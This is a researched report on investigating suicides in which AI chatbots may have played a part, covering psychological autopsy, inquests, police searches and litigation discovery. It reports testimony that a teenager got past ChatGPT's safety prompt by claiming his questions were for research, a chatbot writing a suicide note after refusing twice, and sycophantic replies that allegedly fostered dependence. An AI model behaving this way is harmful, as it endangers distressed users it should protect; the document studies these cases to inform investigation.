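Finally, clinicians turn the material into a diagnosis. One member of the team may write up the case as a short vignette, which a panel of psychiatrists, psychologists and researchers discusses until it agrees, as in *Comparing Childhood Characteristics of Adopted and Non-adopted Individuals Deceased by Suicide*. It's better if the panel members first score the case independently, because consensus can hide how far they disagreed. Some teams also limit what interviewers know in advance. In *Suicide warning signs that are challenging to recognize*, a study of 36 Korean adolescents, the interviewers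 had no prior information about the families. That would be hard to arrange for a death that has been in the newspapers.

A psychological autopsy describes one person. To learn whether something in that description is more common among people who die by suicide, a team needs controls, a comparison group about whom it asks the same questions. Controls may be living people or people who died in other ways. *Impulsivity and aggression in suicide across age and sex* compared 412 suicides in Seville with 182 sudden deaths, mostly natural. An advantage of using dead controls is that both sets of informants are bereaved, but people who die suddenly may have had more illness or drunk more alcohol than the general population.

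### What the method has found, and the attack on it

The best-known finding from psychological autopsies is that most people who die by suicide had a mental disorder. *Psychological autopsy studies of suicide* (Cavanagh, Carson and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 54 studies that had only cases and 22 that also had controls. In the studies without controls, the median share of people with a mental disorder was 91%. In those with controls, it was 90% among people who had died by suicide and 27% among the controls. Mental disorder combined with substance abuse was also more common among those who had died by suicide (38%) than among the controls (6%).

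The reviewers could calculate a population attributable fraction for seven of the studies. This is the share of suicides that would not have happened without mental disorder if the association were wholly causal, and it ranged from 47% to 74%. The reviewers also concluded that researchers had studied social factors too little to say much about them. For decades, investigators using psychological autopsy have asked mostly about psychiatric symptoms, so that is mostly what they have found.

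*Psychological autopsy studies as diagnostic tools* (Hjelmeland and colleagues, 2012) challenged the diagnoses behind the 90% figure. It examined the questions interviewers use to reach a diagnosis and argued that relatives cannot reliably answer most of them. A diagnosis of depression, for example, can depend on whether someone felt worthless nearly every day, and a wife may not know that about her husband even while he is alive. Interviewers often had only a few informants, sometimes years after the death. The paper concluded that researchers should stop using the method to make diagnoses and should instead collect narratives from more people around each death.

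Diagnoses made by psychological autopsy can be consistent without being accurate. *The Role of Adolescence in Development Paths Toward Suicide* cites a validation study by Schneider and colleagues in which agreement exceeded a kappa of 0.84 for most conditions, such as depression, and 0.65 for personality disorders. These figures measure reliability, which is whether the procedure gives the same answer twice. If a mother mistakes exhaustion for depression, two raters who hear her account may make the same wrong diagnosis. Researchers can test accuracy by comparing informants' answers with those of the living people they describe, but such tests can't show how trying to make sense of a suicide might affect a relative's answers.

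Conner, Chapman and colleagues, in *Introducing the psychological autopsy methodology checklist*, still call studies with controls the "research standard" for recent risk factors. Because the quality of studies varies, they offer a 16-item checklist to help readers tell stronger studies from weaker ones. Pirkis, Nicholas and Gunnell also defend the comparison with controls, arguing that suicide is too rare for most other designs. They accept that bereaved informants' memories are a problem, and note that studies based on official registers avoid some of it by using information that officials collected routinely. But a register may not contain a diagnosis, because most people who die by suicide have never been in treatment, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine.

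The association between mental disorder and suicide seems secure, but the figure of 90% does not. The criticism applies more strongly to a single death, where errors cannot average out. Hjelmeland and colleagues recommend instead gathering many detailed accounts from people who knew the person in different ways. In investigating a chatbot's part in a death, these accounts would help more than a diagnosis, because knowing that someone had depression hardly narrows down why he or she died on a particular night.

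### Grief, blame and a pending lawsuit

Bereaved people look for reasons, and can come to see a quarrel they would otherwise have forgotten as the start of the decline that led to the death. *Life Events and Coping Strategies Among Young People Who Died by Suicide* warns of this "search after meaning", in which informants pick out events that could explain the death, and says that knowing the outcome inevitably shapes their answers. *The epistemology of death* (Kaya, Erdem and colleagues, 2026) adds that grief, guilt and social expectation also distort what informants say.

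A chatbot is unusually easy for a family to blame because the company behind it is a stranger to them, whereas a relative may feel responsible for a missed symptom or an argument at home. Guilt can also lead relatives to exaggerate their own failures. Neither tendency makes their accounts false, and a relative who blames the chatbot may be right. But an interviewer should ask what informants saw before asking what they think it meant. The Indian Health Service's *Psychological Autopsy Semi-Structured Interview Format* has a space for the interviewer's comments on the validity of the answers, which would be a good place to record whom informants blame and what they have read.

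A lawsuit adds to the strain. The parent who sues is often also the person who knows most about the dead person's early life. By the time a researcher calls, the parent has told the story to lawyers, and any departure from the complaint could damage the case. Lawyers may advise against the interview or worry that the other side will demand the notes. The interviewer may later testify as an expert, and the side paying for the work has an interest in the result. The chatbot company also has an interest in finding an earlier illness or a troubled home.

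The case of Austin Gordon, who died by suicide in 2025 at 40, shows why it helps to have more than one informant. His mother, Stephanie Gray, sued OpenAI in January 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's design fostered an intimate dependence. OpenAI had already acknowledged that GPT-4o, the model at issue, was overly sycophantic. For *Tell Everyone*, Cole (2026) interviewed Gordon's former partner, Megan Jones, who is not the plaintiff. Jones remembers that he kept his phone face down around people so that he could give them his attention. According to the complaint, he had exchanged pet names with a chatbot by late 2024. Both accounts may be accurate, in which case his friends would have seen little of the behaviour that matters most to the lawsuit.

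After Gordon broke up with Jones in 2025, he told ChatGPT that he still loved her and wanted to get back together. It replied that this was "a bad idea right now" and invited him to keep talking to it. An investigator would want to know whether he tried to contact her afterwards, and how she would have responded if he had. Only she can answer the second question, and she has to answer it knowing that he died. She isn't neutral, since she wants to warn people about AI, but she can describe him from a different position than his mother. Where their accounts agree on a point that neither had reason to invent, an investigator can trust it more.

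### A case-control study of chatbot use

In this invented example, a team conducts psychological autopsies of 100 people who died by suicide and asks the same questions about 200 controls. It finds that 40 of the 100 people who died had used a chatbot for emotional support, compared with 50 of the 200 controls.

Among the dead, the odds of having used a chatbot are 40 to 60. Among the controls they are 50 to 150. The odds ratio is one divided by the other:

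(40 / 60) ÷ (50 / 150) = 2.0.

The team cannot calculate the risk of suicide from its sample, because it chose how many cases and controls to include. But when an outcome is as rare as suicide, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks, provided the controls fairly represent the population from which the cases came. The team could therefore estimate that people who use chatbots in this way die by suicide at about twice the rate of those who do not. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 3.3, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

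Even if people who died by suicide had used chatbots for support more often than controls, the chatbots may have had no effect, because distress could lead people both to confide in chatbots and to kill themselves. Suppose that half of those who died had been in severe distress, against one in eight controls, and that in both groups 60% of people in severe distress used a chatbot for support, as did 20% of everyone else. Then 40% of those who died would have used one, against 25% of controls, even if chatbots had no effect on suicide.

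| | Died, used a chatbot | Died, did not | Control, used a chatbot | Control, did not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40 | 60 | 50 | 150 | 2.0 |
| In severe distress | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Not in severe distress | 10 | 40 | 35 | 140 | 1.0 |

Once the team compares people with similar levels of distress, the association disappears. The risk appeared to double only because there were more distressed people among the dead. Epidemiologists call this confounding, and there is evidence that it is a real concern here. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a large study that followed young people over time and found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on generative AI.

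To adjust for distress, the team would need to know how distressed each person was before he or she began confiding in the chatbot. If the conversations deepened someone's distress, then distress in the last month of life is part of how the chatbot did harm, and adjusting for it would hide a real effect. Relatives can rarely say how distressed the person was before the conversations began, though medical records sometimes show it.

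A drop in visits to clinicians is also hard to interpret. In a survey by Ueda and colleagues (2026), 28.4% of the 511 respondents who had ever seen a mental health professional reported going less often since they began using AI for the same purpose. Chatbots may have done harm by replacing useful treatment, or people may have gone less often because treatment was failing, in which case the lost visits would be another sign of distress.

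An odds ratio of 2.0 could also arise because one group's informants know more than the other's. Suppose that 40% of both groups really used chatbots for support, so there is no association. The families of the dead have searched phones and laptops and found all 40 users. The controls' relatives have had no reason to search, and know of only 50 of the 80 users among them. The team would again calculate 2.0. It could ask living controls directly, but then the controls would describe themselves while relatives described the dead, a mismatch that the psychiatrist David Brent called "asymmetry of informants". Using account records for both groups would be better.

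Even a sound odds ratio would average over very different conversations. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) describes a woman who showed her suicide note to ChatGPT, which refuted every reason in it using things she had said in earlier chats. A yes-or-no question about emotional support would put her in the same category as someone a chatbot had encouraged to die. The team would have to read the transcripts to tell the two cases apart.

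### What a transcript adds

Sophie Rottenberg's parents knew that she was unwell. In the autumn of 2024 she complained of anxiety and poor sleep, and by Thanksgiving she was using the word depression. Her mother, Laura Reiley, told Hepburn in *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter's ChatGPT Log* that Sophie called from West Virginia on 14 December to say she had considered taking her life. Her parents drove there to fetch her, and she persuaded them that it had been a freakish moment. She died on 4 February 2025. The family searched her texts, voicemails and journals for an explanation. Six months after her death, her best friend thought of looking for a ChatGPT log and found one of nearly 1,800 pages.

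A psychological autopsy in those six months would probably have found a depressive illness, a search for work, physical symptoms that doctors could not explain and one known crisis. It would have missed the persistent suicidal thoughts that she confided only to ChatGPT. Weeks before the call from West Virginia, she had told it that she would kill herself after Thanksgiving. The informants would have reported honestly that they knew of no chatbot confidant, and a researcher would have recorded her as having none.

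The transcript is a first-person record made at the time, so it is free of the hindsight that affects interviews. It can show when the person who died had a thought that no relative could have observed. Such records may matter most for people who show little in public. Only two of the 13 young people in Nestadt's project had posted anything on social media that looked like a warning sign.

The log also changes how an investigator should read a suicide note, which psychological autopsies have always treated as the dead person's own words. Chatterjee reports that ChatGPT twice refused to write Sophie's note, then wrote it when she asked a third time. Reiley said the result did not sound like her daughter. Anyone who analysed the note for signs of Sophie's state of mind would have been partly analysing a language model's writing patterns. Investigators of any recent suicide should look for earlier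 drafts before they rely on a note.

But the transcript contains only what Sophie chose to tell the chatbot, and the chatbot influenced that choice. She had used a popular Reddit prompt to make it act as a therapist named Harry, which invited her to talk as a patient. It praised her courage in disclosing suicidal thoughts, which may have encouraged her to disclose more of them there. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the log for Chatterjee, said that she would have asked when the first suicidal thought of the day had come and what had happened just before, and that Sophie's reluctance to tell her therapist called for exploration. The chatbot did not pursue these questions, so the log may not contain the answers that would now help most. The log also doesn't show what Sophie did after closing the laptop. ChatGPT gave her the number of the 988 crisis line, and nobody knows whether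 she called it.

Reiley believes that without ChatGPT, more of her daughter's distress would have spilled over into her relationships with real people, and that "she might be alive today". She described ChatGPT to Hepburn as a release valve that let Sophie keep her secret. Reiley knew Sophie well and has read the log, and she and her husband chose not to sue. Her hypothesis is a serious one, but it is still a judgement about what would have happened without ChatGPT. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and told Chatterjee that its safeguards are meant to identify distress and guide people to real-world help. That statement does not address whether ChatGPT took the place of such help.

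Some evidence counts against Reiley's explanation. Studies suggest that about half of people who die by suicide tell nobody beforehand, and most of those studies predate chatbots. Speaking of Suicide (2025) notes that some people stay silent because they do not want anyone to stop them, and both Reiley and Whiteside think Sophie was ashamed. Even without ChatGPT, she might have told no one. But she did call her parents in December, so she was able to tell them in at least one crisis. An investigator should compare the log from the hours before that call with the log from her last days. If ChatGPT urged her to call her parents in December but later helped her to manage alone, that would support Reiley. If it gave much the same advice both times, something other than its advice probably explains the difference.

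Reading a transcript also affects how informants feel and what they recall. Reiley's first reaction to the log was "blind rage". She now recalls that Sophie was slow to get up that winter and had clearly been on her phone for a while, which would have meant little to her before. What the family wrote or told others in the first six months is therefore valuable, because the transcript could not have influenced it.

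### No protocol yet covers chatbots

As of December 2026, no published psychological autopsy study or protocol appears to include chatbot use. *Is there still a place for psychological autopsy in suicide research?* (2024) recommends that the method incorporate modern communication channels. Kaya and colleagues' July 2026 review of psychological autopsy and artificial intelligence discusses social media, private messages and search histories, and the use of software to analyse them, but not conversations with chatbots. The interview guide in *The role of informal caregivers in suicide prevention for men* (2025) has six categories, from physical health to money, and none concerns chatbots.

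The closest existing studies each lack part of the method. Morrin and colleagues used paired raters, as a good psychological autopsy would, but had no interviews or controls, and Chung and colleagues had only news stories. Psychiatric Times (2025) suggests that clinicians ask living patients whether they use chatbots, whether they have followed a chatbot's advice, and whether they have told it things they have kept from their family. An interviewer could ask an informant the first two questions with little change, but answering the third requires the chat transcript, since a relative cannot report what the person kept from the family.

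A team could add chatbots to the method with few changes. Interviewers would ask every informant about chatbot use as neutrally as they ask about alcohol or social media, and before anyone mentioned a transcript. One pair of raters would judge the case from interviews and ordinary records, and a second pair would also read the complete chat log. Comparing their conclusions would show how much the log had added, and perhaps how much it had distracted the second pair from the other evidence. Recruiting controls would be the hardest part, because the team would have to ask living people to hand over months of private conversations, and those with the most to hide would be the most likely to refuse.

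## Coroners, medical examiners and police

Coroners and police can compel evidence, while researchers who carry out psychological autopsies depend on families who agree to talk. A coroner in England and Wales can order people to testify and hand over documents, and police can search a dead person's phone. Coroners have also stated officially that social media and a web forum contributed to deaths, but as of December 2026 none appears to have said this about a chatbot.

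### How an inquest reaches a finding

A coroner investigates deaths that seem violent or unnatural, or that have no known cause. Government Events' conference slides, *What Can Be Learnt from Coroners' Inquests and 'Prevention of Future Deaths'*, list the four questions an inquest must answer: who died, and how, when and where. "How" normally means by what means, which is narrower than why. If the state may have failed to protect the person's life, as in many prison deaths, "how" also covers the circumstances of the death.

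Few deaths in which AI is implicated would fall into that wider category, but coroners have some discretion over how widely to investigate. Doughty Street Chambers' *Social media user data and inquest practice after Jools' Law* (2026) cites *Dove* (2023), in which the Court of Appeal held that a coroner examining a suicide can consider what made the person's mental health worse, and then whether those factors caused the death. A coroner could therefore consider whether months of conversation with a chatbot worsened a person's illness and so led to their suicide.

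By law, a coroner cannot word a conclusion in a way that appears to decide civil liability or a named person's criminal liability. A coroner could record that a chatbot's replies contributed to a death, but not that the company was negligent.

Coroners once needed proof beyond reasonable doubt to record a suicide. In *Maughan* (2020), the Supreme Court held by three to two that the balance of probabilities is enough. The coroner has to find it more likely than not that the person acted deliberately and intended to die. A conclusion of suicide does not require the coroner to decide why the person acted, so it leaves open whether anything or anyone else contributed.

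A coroner can record that something contributed to a death only if it probably made a more than minimal contribution. The test sets one threshold for how sure the coroner must be and another for how large the contribution must be. A coroner who is almost certain that a chatbot's reply played a small but more than minimal part can therefore record it, but a 30% chance that the reply was decisive is not enough.

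Population figures alone will rarely meet the test. In *Chidlow* (2019), a case about a delayed ambulance, the High Court accepted that a group's survival rate does not by itself prove that one patient would have lived. The same would apply to a study of chatbot users.

If an investigation reveals a risk of further deaths, the coroner must send a prevention of future deaths report to a person or organisation with the power to act. The recipient has 56 days to set out the action it will take or explain why it will take none. The coroner cannot dictate what action to take, and the law sets no penalty for ignoring the report.

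These reports are public, but researchers have struggled to find the relevant ones. According to Government Events, Georgia Richards, who runs a database of the reports, found that only one in five reports on suicides carried the official "suicide" label. In April 2026 the Chief Coroner stopped labelling reports because users could search their full text. Anyone can now search for a chatbot's name, but will miss any death for which the coroner chose not to write a report.

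### Luca Cella Walker

Luca Walker, a 16-year-old from Hampshire, died in May 2025, and Christopher Wilkinson held the inquest in Winchester in March 2026. Coroners seldom publish their findings except in prevention reports, so the public knows about this inquest mainly through journalists who covered it. Particle.news' *Inquest Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safeguards Before Suicide*, a summary of press coverage, reports that police recovered Luca's phone and found 14 farewell messages to family and friends. Police also found that, at about 12.30 on the night of his death, he had asked ChatGPT about a way of ending his life. His parents told the court they had not known he was struggling.

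Detective Sergeant Garry Knight testified that ChatGPT had prompted Luca to seek help, but that a user could get past the prompt by saying the questions were for research, and that the chatbot had then supplied the information. His testimony is good evidence of what happened in the conversation, but weaker evidence of how ChatGPT's safeguards worked in general, which an officer could not know from reading a phone. OpenAI responded that it was updating ChatGPT to detect distress better and direct users to support.

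Wilkinson recorded a conclusion of suicide. He said he was concerned about the influence of chatbots but could not mandate changes to them. His published remarks, including the one The Guardian reported about ChatGPT not stopping the conversation, describe the product's behaviour but do not amount to a finding that it contributed to Luca's death. It is unclear from the coverage whether he later sent OpenAI a prevention of future deaths report, which he had the power to do.

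He may have had good reason to stop there. The court heard from friends that Luca had described a "bully or be bullied" culture at a former school, and the coroner noted that an earlier student's death had affected Luca. He may already have learned much of what he asked ChatGPT from that death, although he still thought it worth asking. The times of the farewell messages would help, because if he wrote them before he opened ChatGPT, he had probably already made up his mind, and the information is less likely to have changed the outcome. The press accounts describe only the last night, and any earlier conversations might matter more.

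The OECD's *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026), an entry labelled "AI generated", says that ChatGPT's failure to block harmful information "directly contributed to his death". The coroner, Wilkinson, is not reported to have made that finding. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that tracks AI incidents, says that such entries do not represent its official views, but anyone who counts deaths from them would still record a causal finding that sounds official.

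### Two findings that online material contributed

Molly Russell was 14 when she died in November 2017. At her inquest in September 2022, the senior coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she died by harming herself while she was depressed and suffering "the negative effects of online content", as quoted by the online safety charity SWGfL (2022). He thought it would be unsafe to call her death a suicide. He also found that the content had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way, according to Leigh Day's *Molly Russell's family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022), a statement from her family's solicitors.

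The coroner could say this because he had seen much of what Molly saw. Of the 16,300 posts she saved, liked or shared on Instagram in her last six months, about 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. In his view, they normalised her condition and offered nothing to counterbalance it. The evidence arrived late. The Molly Rose Foundation (2025), a charity set up in Molly's memory, says her family had to ask for an adjournment just before the original hearing because Meta, Instagram's owner, had not followed the coroner's directions. Meta did not disclose examples of more than 1,000 posts she had engaged with, and the accounts Instagram had suggested to her, until the month before the final hearing.

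Even with this data, the coroner had to infer the effect on Molly from the nature of the posts, how many she had engaged with and what was known of her illness. A like shows that she saw a post and reacted to it, but not what she thought. A chatbot transcript would be better evidence of what a user thought because it contains the user's own replies. After the inquest, the coroner wrote to Meta, Pinterest, Twitter, Snapchat and the government. Leigh Day's *Molly Russell coroner calls on social media companies to take action* (2022) reports that he suggested an independent regulator for online content.

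The second finding is closer to one a coroner might one day make about a chatbot. Leo Barber, aged 16, died in November 2023 while under the care of crisis mental health services. That August he had opened an account on a forum where people discuss suicide. In *Leo Barber*, a prevention of future deaths report to Google, Gritt (2025) found that the forum had "contributed to causing his death".

The coroner, Edmund Gritt, reasoned that Leo was probably suicidal before he found the forum, and that none of the posts in evidence expressly urged him to die. But he said the forum gave a very vulnerable boy a place where he might find collective approval. When Leo wrote about his plan, the replies discouraged the method he had in mind but not the decision itself. Gritt concluded that the forum had probably reinforced that decision. He also noted that Leo had read other posts there that the inquest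 never saw.

The reasoning is persuasive, and it would apply to a chatbot that treated a user's plan to die as settled. But Gritt did not say that Leo would have lived without the forum. A coroner can find that something contributed to a death by strengthening the person's decision, without deciding whether the person would have made the same decision and acted on it anyway. The counterfactual test for a contributing cause is stricter. A coroner's finding is therefore strong evidence that something played a part, but weaker evidence that the person would have lived without it.

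In the Barber case, Gritt relied on signs that the chatbot approved. Such signs appear to have been missing in Luca Walker's case, where the reported evidence concerned information the chatbot gave him. If the rest of Luca's transcript had shown ChatGPT endorsing his decision, Wilkinson would have had grounds for a similar finding.

### How coroners get data from companies

Gritt had the forum posts only because Leo's parents could give the police what they believed were his usernames and passwords. Without them, he wrote, his investigation would have been "frustrated and incomplete". He had also tried a newer route through Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator.

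Coroners can order people to produce documents in any investigation, but they have often struggled to use this power on technology companies. Bevan Brittan's *Coronial investigative powers, social media and the death of a child* quotes official guidance that coroners had difficulty working out whom to send notices to and how to word them. Section 101 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets coroners go through Ofcom instead when the dead person was a child. Ofcom can require a service to disclose what the child saw, how they came to see it, how they interacted with it, and what they posted.

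Later laws were meant to prevent data from being lost before anyone asked for it. Outer Temple Chambers identifies section 124 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 as the key provision. An earlier version covered only children whom a coroner suspected of having taken their own lives, but 5Rights Foundation's *5Rights welcomes data bill changes on access to data for child inquests* reports that the government dropped this restriction. The change matters because a coroner may not know at the start whether a death was suicide. A further measure, known as Jools' Law, would make notifying Ofcom the default after a child's death.

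| Power | In force | Whose death | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coroner's own notice | Since 2013 | Anyone's | Orders a person or company to produce documents |
| Online Safety Act, section 101 | Since April 2024 | A child's | Lets Ofcom demand data from a service on the coroner's behalf |
| Data (Use and Access) Act, section 124 | Since September 2025 | A child's | Makes Ofcom order services to preserve data once a coroner asks for information |
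| Jools' Law (Crime and Policing Act 2026, section 247) | Not yet in force in July 2026 | A child aged 5 to 17 | Makes the senior coroner notify Ofcom unless the death needs no investigation or online activity is irrelevant; services keep data for six months, which the coroner can ask to extend |

Gritt used section 101 but got nothing from Google. According to his report, the company said that Google LLC holds the data and is in the United States, where the law prohibits it from complying. Google (2025) replied on 3 December that the US Stored Communications Act bars it from producing stored content except in limited circumstances, which it did not think applied. It had told Ofcom that it could not comply with any formal notice, "if one had been issued". This wording suggests that Ofcom may never have issued one, in which case nobody has tested whether Google would have defied it.

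Google also pointed out that Gritt's report does not suggest that Leo found the forum through its search engine. It listed its protections for people who search for suicide, and said it was discussing access to data with Ofcom and the government. Its legal argument is limited, because the letter does not discuss records such as login times, which the US statute protects less strictly than the content of communications. Such records could not have shown what Leo read, but they might have helped to establish when he was active.

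The letter lists other routes to the content, and each has a drawback. Police can ask through the US government, but only in a criminal matter. A user can choose someone in advance to receive account data after death, though few 16-year-olds are likely to do so. Relatives can apply for a US court order, using a template from Google, but a family that is grieving, divided or unwilling to look may never apply.

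OpenAI is also an American company and could make the same objection, although US courts do not appear to have settled whether the statute protects a conversation with a chatbot. A coroner would first have to show that the Online Safety Act regulates the chatbot. The Act covers search services, pornography sites and services where users encounter what other users share. Ofcom said in November 2024 that it also covers some chatbots, such as those that users build and share with one another and those that search several websites for answers. A chatbot that only converses with one user at a time may fall outside the Act. ChatGPT can search the web, so the Act probably covers that function, but it is unclear whether section 101 would apply to a conversation in which ChatGPT never searched. Ministers have spoken of closing this gap. There is no public record of a coroner using section 101 to obtain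 data from a chatbot company.

A simpler limit is that section 101 applies only to children, so it would have covered Luca Walker but would not cover an adult. Another prevention report, *Chloe Macdermott* (Rogers, 2023), shows that coroners face the same problem after adult deaths. Macdermott was 43 when she died by suicide in 2021, after researching suicide online and planning her death with two other people. The coroner, Paul Rogers, wrote to Ofcom, Google and Amazon, among others, about the online sale of a product and about forums that encourage suicide. Ofcom's power would not help a coroner today get the chatbot history of someone her age.

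The power also does not cover a killer's conversations, because it concerns the online activity of the child who died. The public inquiry into the 2024 Southport killings, in which a teenager murdered three girls, examined the attacker's online activity. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) reports that the inquiry found its powers to obtain such information inadequate.

### What police look for, and what they miss

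When police attend a sudden death, they usually try first to find out whether someone else was involved. Once they have ruled out a crime, they have less reason to examine the dead person's phone and fewer legal means of getting data from app companies. Police could investigate a person for encouraging a suicide, but if the encouragement came from a chatbot, there may be no obvious suspect and so no criminal investigation to support a request for data.

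*R (Roome) v Senior Coroner for Gloucestershire* (Warby and Williams, 2026), a High Court judgment of July 2026, shows how limited a device search can be. Julian "Jools" Sweeney, whose mother campaigned for Jools' Law, died in April 2022 aged 14. His inquest lasted less than 30 minutes. A detective sergeant had told the coroner that police had examined his devices and found nothing of note. The judgment describes what that examination involved.

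The officer, who had no training in digital forensics, went through Julian's iPhone by hand and could see only what an ordinary user would see. He was logged out of Snapchat, so she could not check it. She knew of one TikTok account, and his mother, Ellen Roome, later identified two more. A colleague's software could not display the iPad's images, audio or video, and the officer did not open its photos and videos because she assumed they matched those on the phone. TikTok would not give her data without a court order, which she could not get because she was not investigating a serious enough offence. She later accepted that there could be material police had not reviewed.

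Investigators whom Roome hired found that a stranger had contacted Julian on Instagram a week before his death, pretending to be a girl he knew. They found no activity on his account after that exchange and thought the stranger might have taken it over, possibly to blackmail him. Roome also obtained data showing about 30 TikTok logins a day, and suspects that Julian died unintentionally while attempting an online challenge. These explanations conflict, and none has yet been proved. The court ordered a fresh inquest because the first inquiry was insufficient and new evidence had emerged. It could do so without finding that the outcome would change.

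TikTok told the court that it had deleted some data on Julian's behaviour under its normal retention policy before anyone told it of his death, though it still had his login records and lists of videos he had liked. Doughty Street Chambers cautions against reading the judgment as a ruling about social media, since some of the court's reasons concerned witnesses and the scene. Even so, the case suggests that in England a chatbot log found months after a death, as Sophie Rottenberg's was, could be grounds for asking for a new inquest.

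Finding chatbot messages on a phone may also do little to explain a death. Charlotte Leader, aged 23, lay dead in her flat in Bolton for about a year before anyone found her. Particle.news' *Coroner Leaves Cause Unresolved in Bolton Woman's Death* reports that she asked ChatGPT for help in her last recorded messages, on 30 July 2024, and that police said she had no other contacts. Detectives found no clear sign of suicidal intent, the pathologist could not determine the cause of death, and the coroner recorded an open conclusion. The messages suggest how alone she was, but without a cause of death, nobody can say whether a different reply could have saved her.

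Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who lived in Rabieh, Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. He left a video that made his father, Charbel, suspect that something was wrong. Lebanon's Internal Security Forces began examining Mathias's devices, but the family say they heard nothing for three months, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In that time, friends' memories fade, and relatives who do not know that a chatbot may have been involved cannot ask the company to preserve its records. The reports do not explain the delay, so it may have been ordinary for such a search.

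Charbel Habib has since joined the California litigation against OpenAI. The company argues in that litigation that ChatGPT is a service and so falls outside product liability law. Habib's lawyers at Tech Justice Law write that a police investigation "found no family or emotional cause for his death". Investigators may well have looked for one and found none, but Julian Sweeney's case shows how much a police search can miss, and relatives and friends often do not know of someone's suicidal thoughts. Ruling out a family quarrel also does not show that the chatbot caused the death.

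The order in which certain ideas appeared may be more useful evidence. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT led Mathias, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports that, by his father's count, the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. On the back of a painting, Mathias had written: "The flourishing mind suffers in the presence of MAN." Because he wrote this outside the chat, it is valuable evidence that he had absorbed the idea. But according to Focal News, the conversations changed after he mentioned reading a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Stoic emperor, and he could have found the same vocabulary there. Police could compare the date of the painting with the chats, and the chats with the book, to see where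 the idea that flourishing people suffer first appeared.

### Death certificates in the United States

Most American deaths that might involve a chatbot will not have an inquest. A medical examiner or coroner certifies the cause and manner of death, usually without a public hearing. Medical examiners are doctors, and coroners are often elected officials without medical training. The cause is the injury or disease that killed the person. The manner is normally one of five categories: natural, accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined.

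The death certificate has a space for other significant conditions that contributed to the death, which certifiers use for illnesses such as heart disease or depression, and another for how the injury happened. Neither is meant for recording the conduct of someone who encouraged the death. If a person deliberately ends their own life, the manner of death is suicide, whatever anyone else said beforehand.

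A ruling on the manner of death leaves open who was responsible. Conrad Roy's death in Massachusetts in 2014 was officially ruled a suicide, but in 2017 a judge convicted his girlfriend, Michelle Carter, of involuntary manslaughter for pressing him to go through with it. A death certificate that says "suicide" is therefore not evidence for or against a chatbot having played a part, and neither OpenAI nor a bereaved family could fairly cite it as such.

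The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also uses death certificates in its National Violent Death Reporting System. Staff in each state combine them with police, medical examiner and toxicology reports, then code the circumstances of each death, such as a mental health problem, a lost job or an earlier disclosure of suicidal intent. The system appears to have no standard field for chatbot use. Staff also write short narratives, which researchers can search for words such as "ChatGPT", but they can mention a chatbot only if a police officer or death investigator found the conversations and thought them worth reporting. A low count could therefore mean that chatbots seldom play a part or that few investigators check for chatbot conversations.

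## Lawsuits and the disclosure of company records

The company that runs a chatbot usually has a fuller copy of the conversations than police or relatives can find. It may also hold records relatives have not seen, such as safety scores for each message and the results of tests before release. In the United States, a family that sues can ask a judge to order the company to hand over these records. Judges have ordered OpenAI to hand over records on a very large scale in other disputes. As of December 2026, no trial appears to have decided whether a chatbot contributed to a death.

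### How discovery works

A family's lawyer usually starts with a preservation demand, a letter telling the company not to delete anything relevant. Speed matters because OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days. Judges can also order preservation. In The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang made the company keep all output it would otherwise have deleted. *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (Willison, 2025) reports that she lifted that duty on 9 October 2025, but that logs the company had already saved would stay accessible. Some chats that people deleted in mid-2025 may therefore have survived.

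Once the case is under way, each side sends the other written requests for documents. In California the recipient has 30 days to respond. A family might ask for the whole chat history, the safety system's records on the account, and emails about the decision to release the model. The company might object that a request is too broad or invades other users' privacy. If the lawyers cannot agree, the side that wants the documents files a motion to compel, and the judge decides.

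In the copyright litigation, the news publishers asked for 120 million ChatGPT logs and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, according to National Law Review. OpenAI then proposed to run keyword searches and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected this and ordered the company to hand over all 20 million in anonymised form. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that OpenAI had failed to explain why users' privacy was at risk. A family should resist keyword searches too, because a search for "suicide" would miss a conversation in which the chatbot talked someone out of visiting a friend.

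At a deposition, lawyers question a witness under oath before the trial. An engineer, for example, could explain what a safety score meant and whether anyone at the company saw it. The company's lawyers can also question relatives, friends and therapists, and a family that sues over a suicide generally has to disclose the person's psychiatric records. Discovery can therefore gather much of the same information as a psychological autopsy, and it can also compel unwilling witnesses to answer. But lawyers ask the questions that help their own side, and the work is slow. In a memorandum accompanying the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), lawyers for seven plaintiffs estimated that preparing eight ChatGPT cases would require deposing at least 20 company staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses.

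Much of this material is sensitive, so the judge usually issues a protective order, which limits who may read it and how they may use it. Typically the lawyers, their experts and the court can see confidential documents, and must return or destroy them when the case ends. Companies hand over more under such an order, but outsiders see almost none of it.

Each side's experts then study the evidence and give opinions on questions such as what caused the death. In federal court, they normally have to set out their opinions and reasons in a written report. California's state courts require less in writing, so lawyers there learn more from deposing the experts.

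The public usually sees the evidence in detail for the first time when lawyers show exhibits to a jury. California's courts presume that their records are open to the public, and a judge needs an overriding reason to seal them. That presumption does not cover documents that lawyers file only with a discovery motion. Years of litigation could pass without anyone outside the case reading a complete transcript.

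Four kinds of record matter most to the question of cause, and families have no other dependable way to compel them.

| Record | What it could help to establish | What judges are publicly known to have ordered |
|---|---|---|
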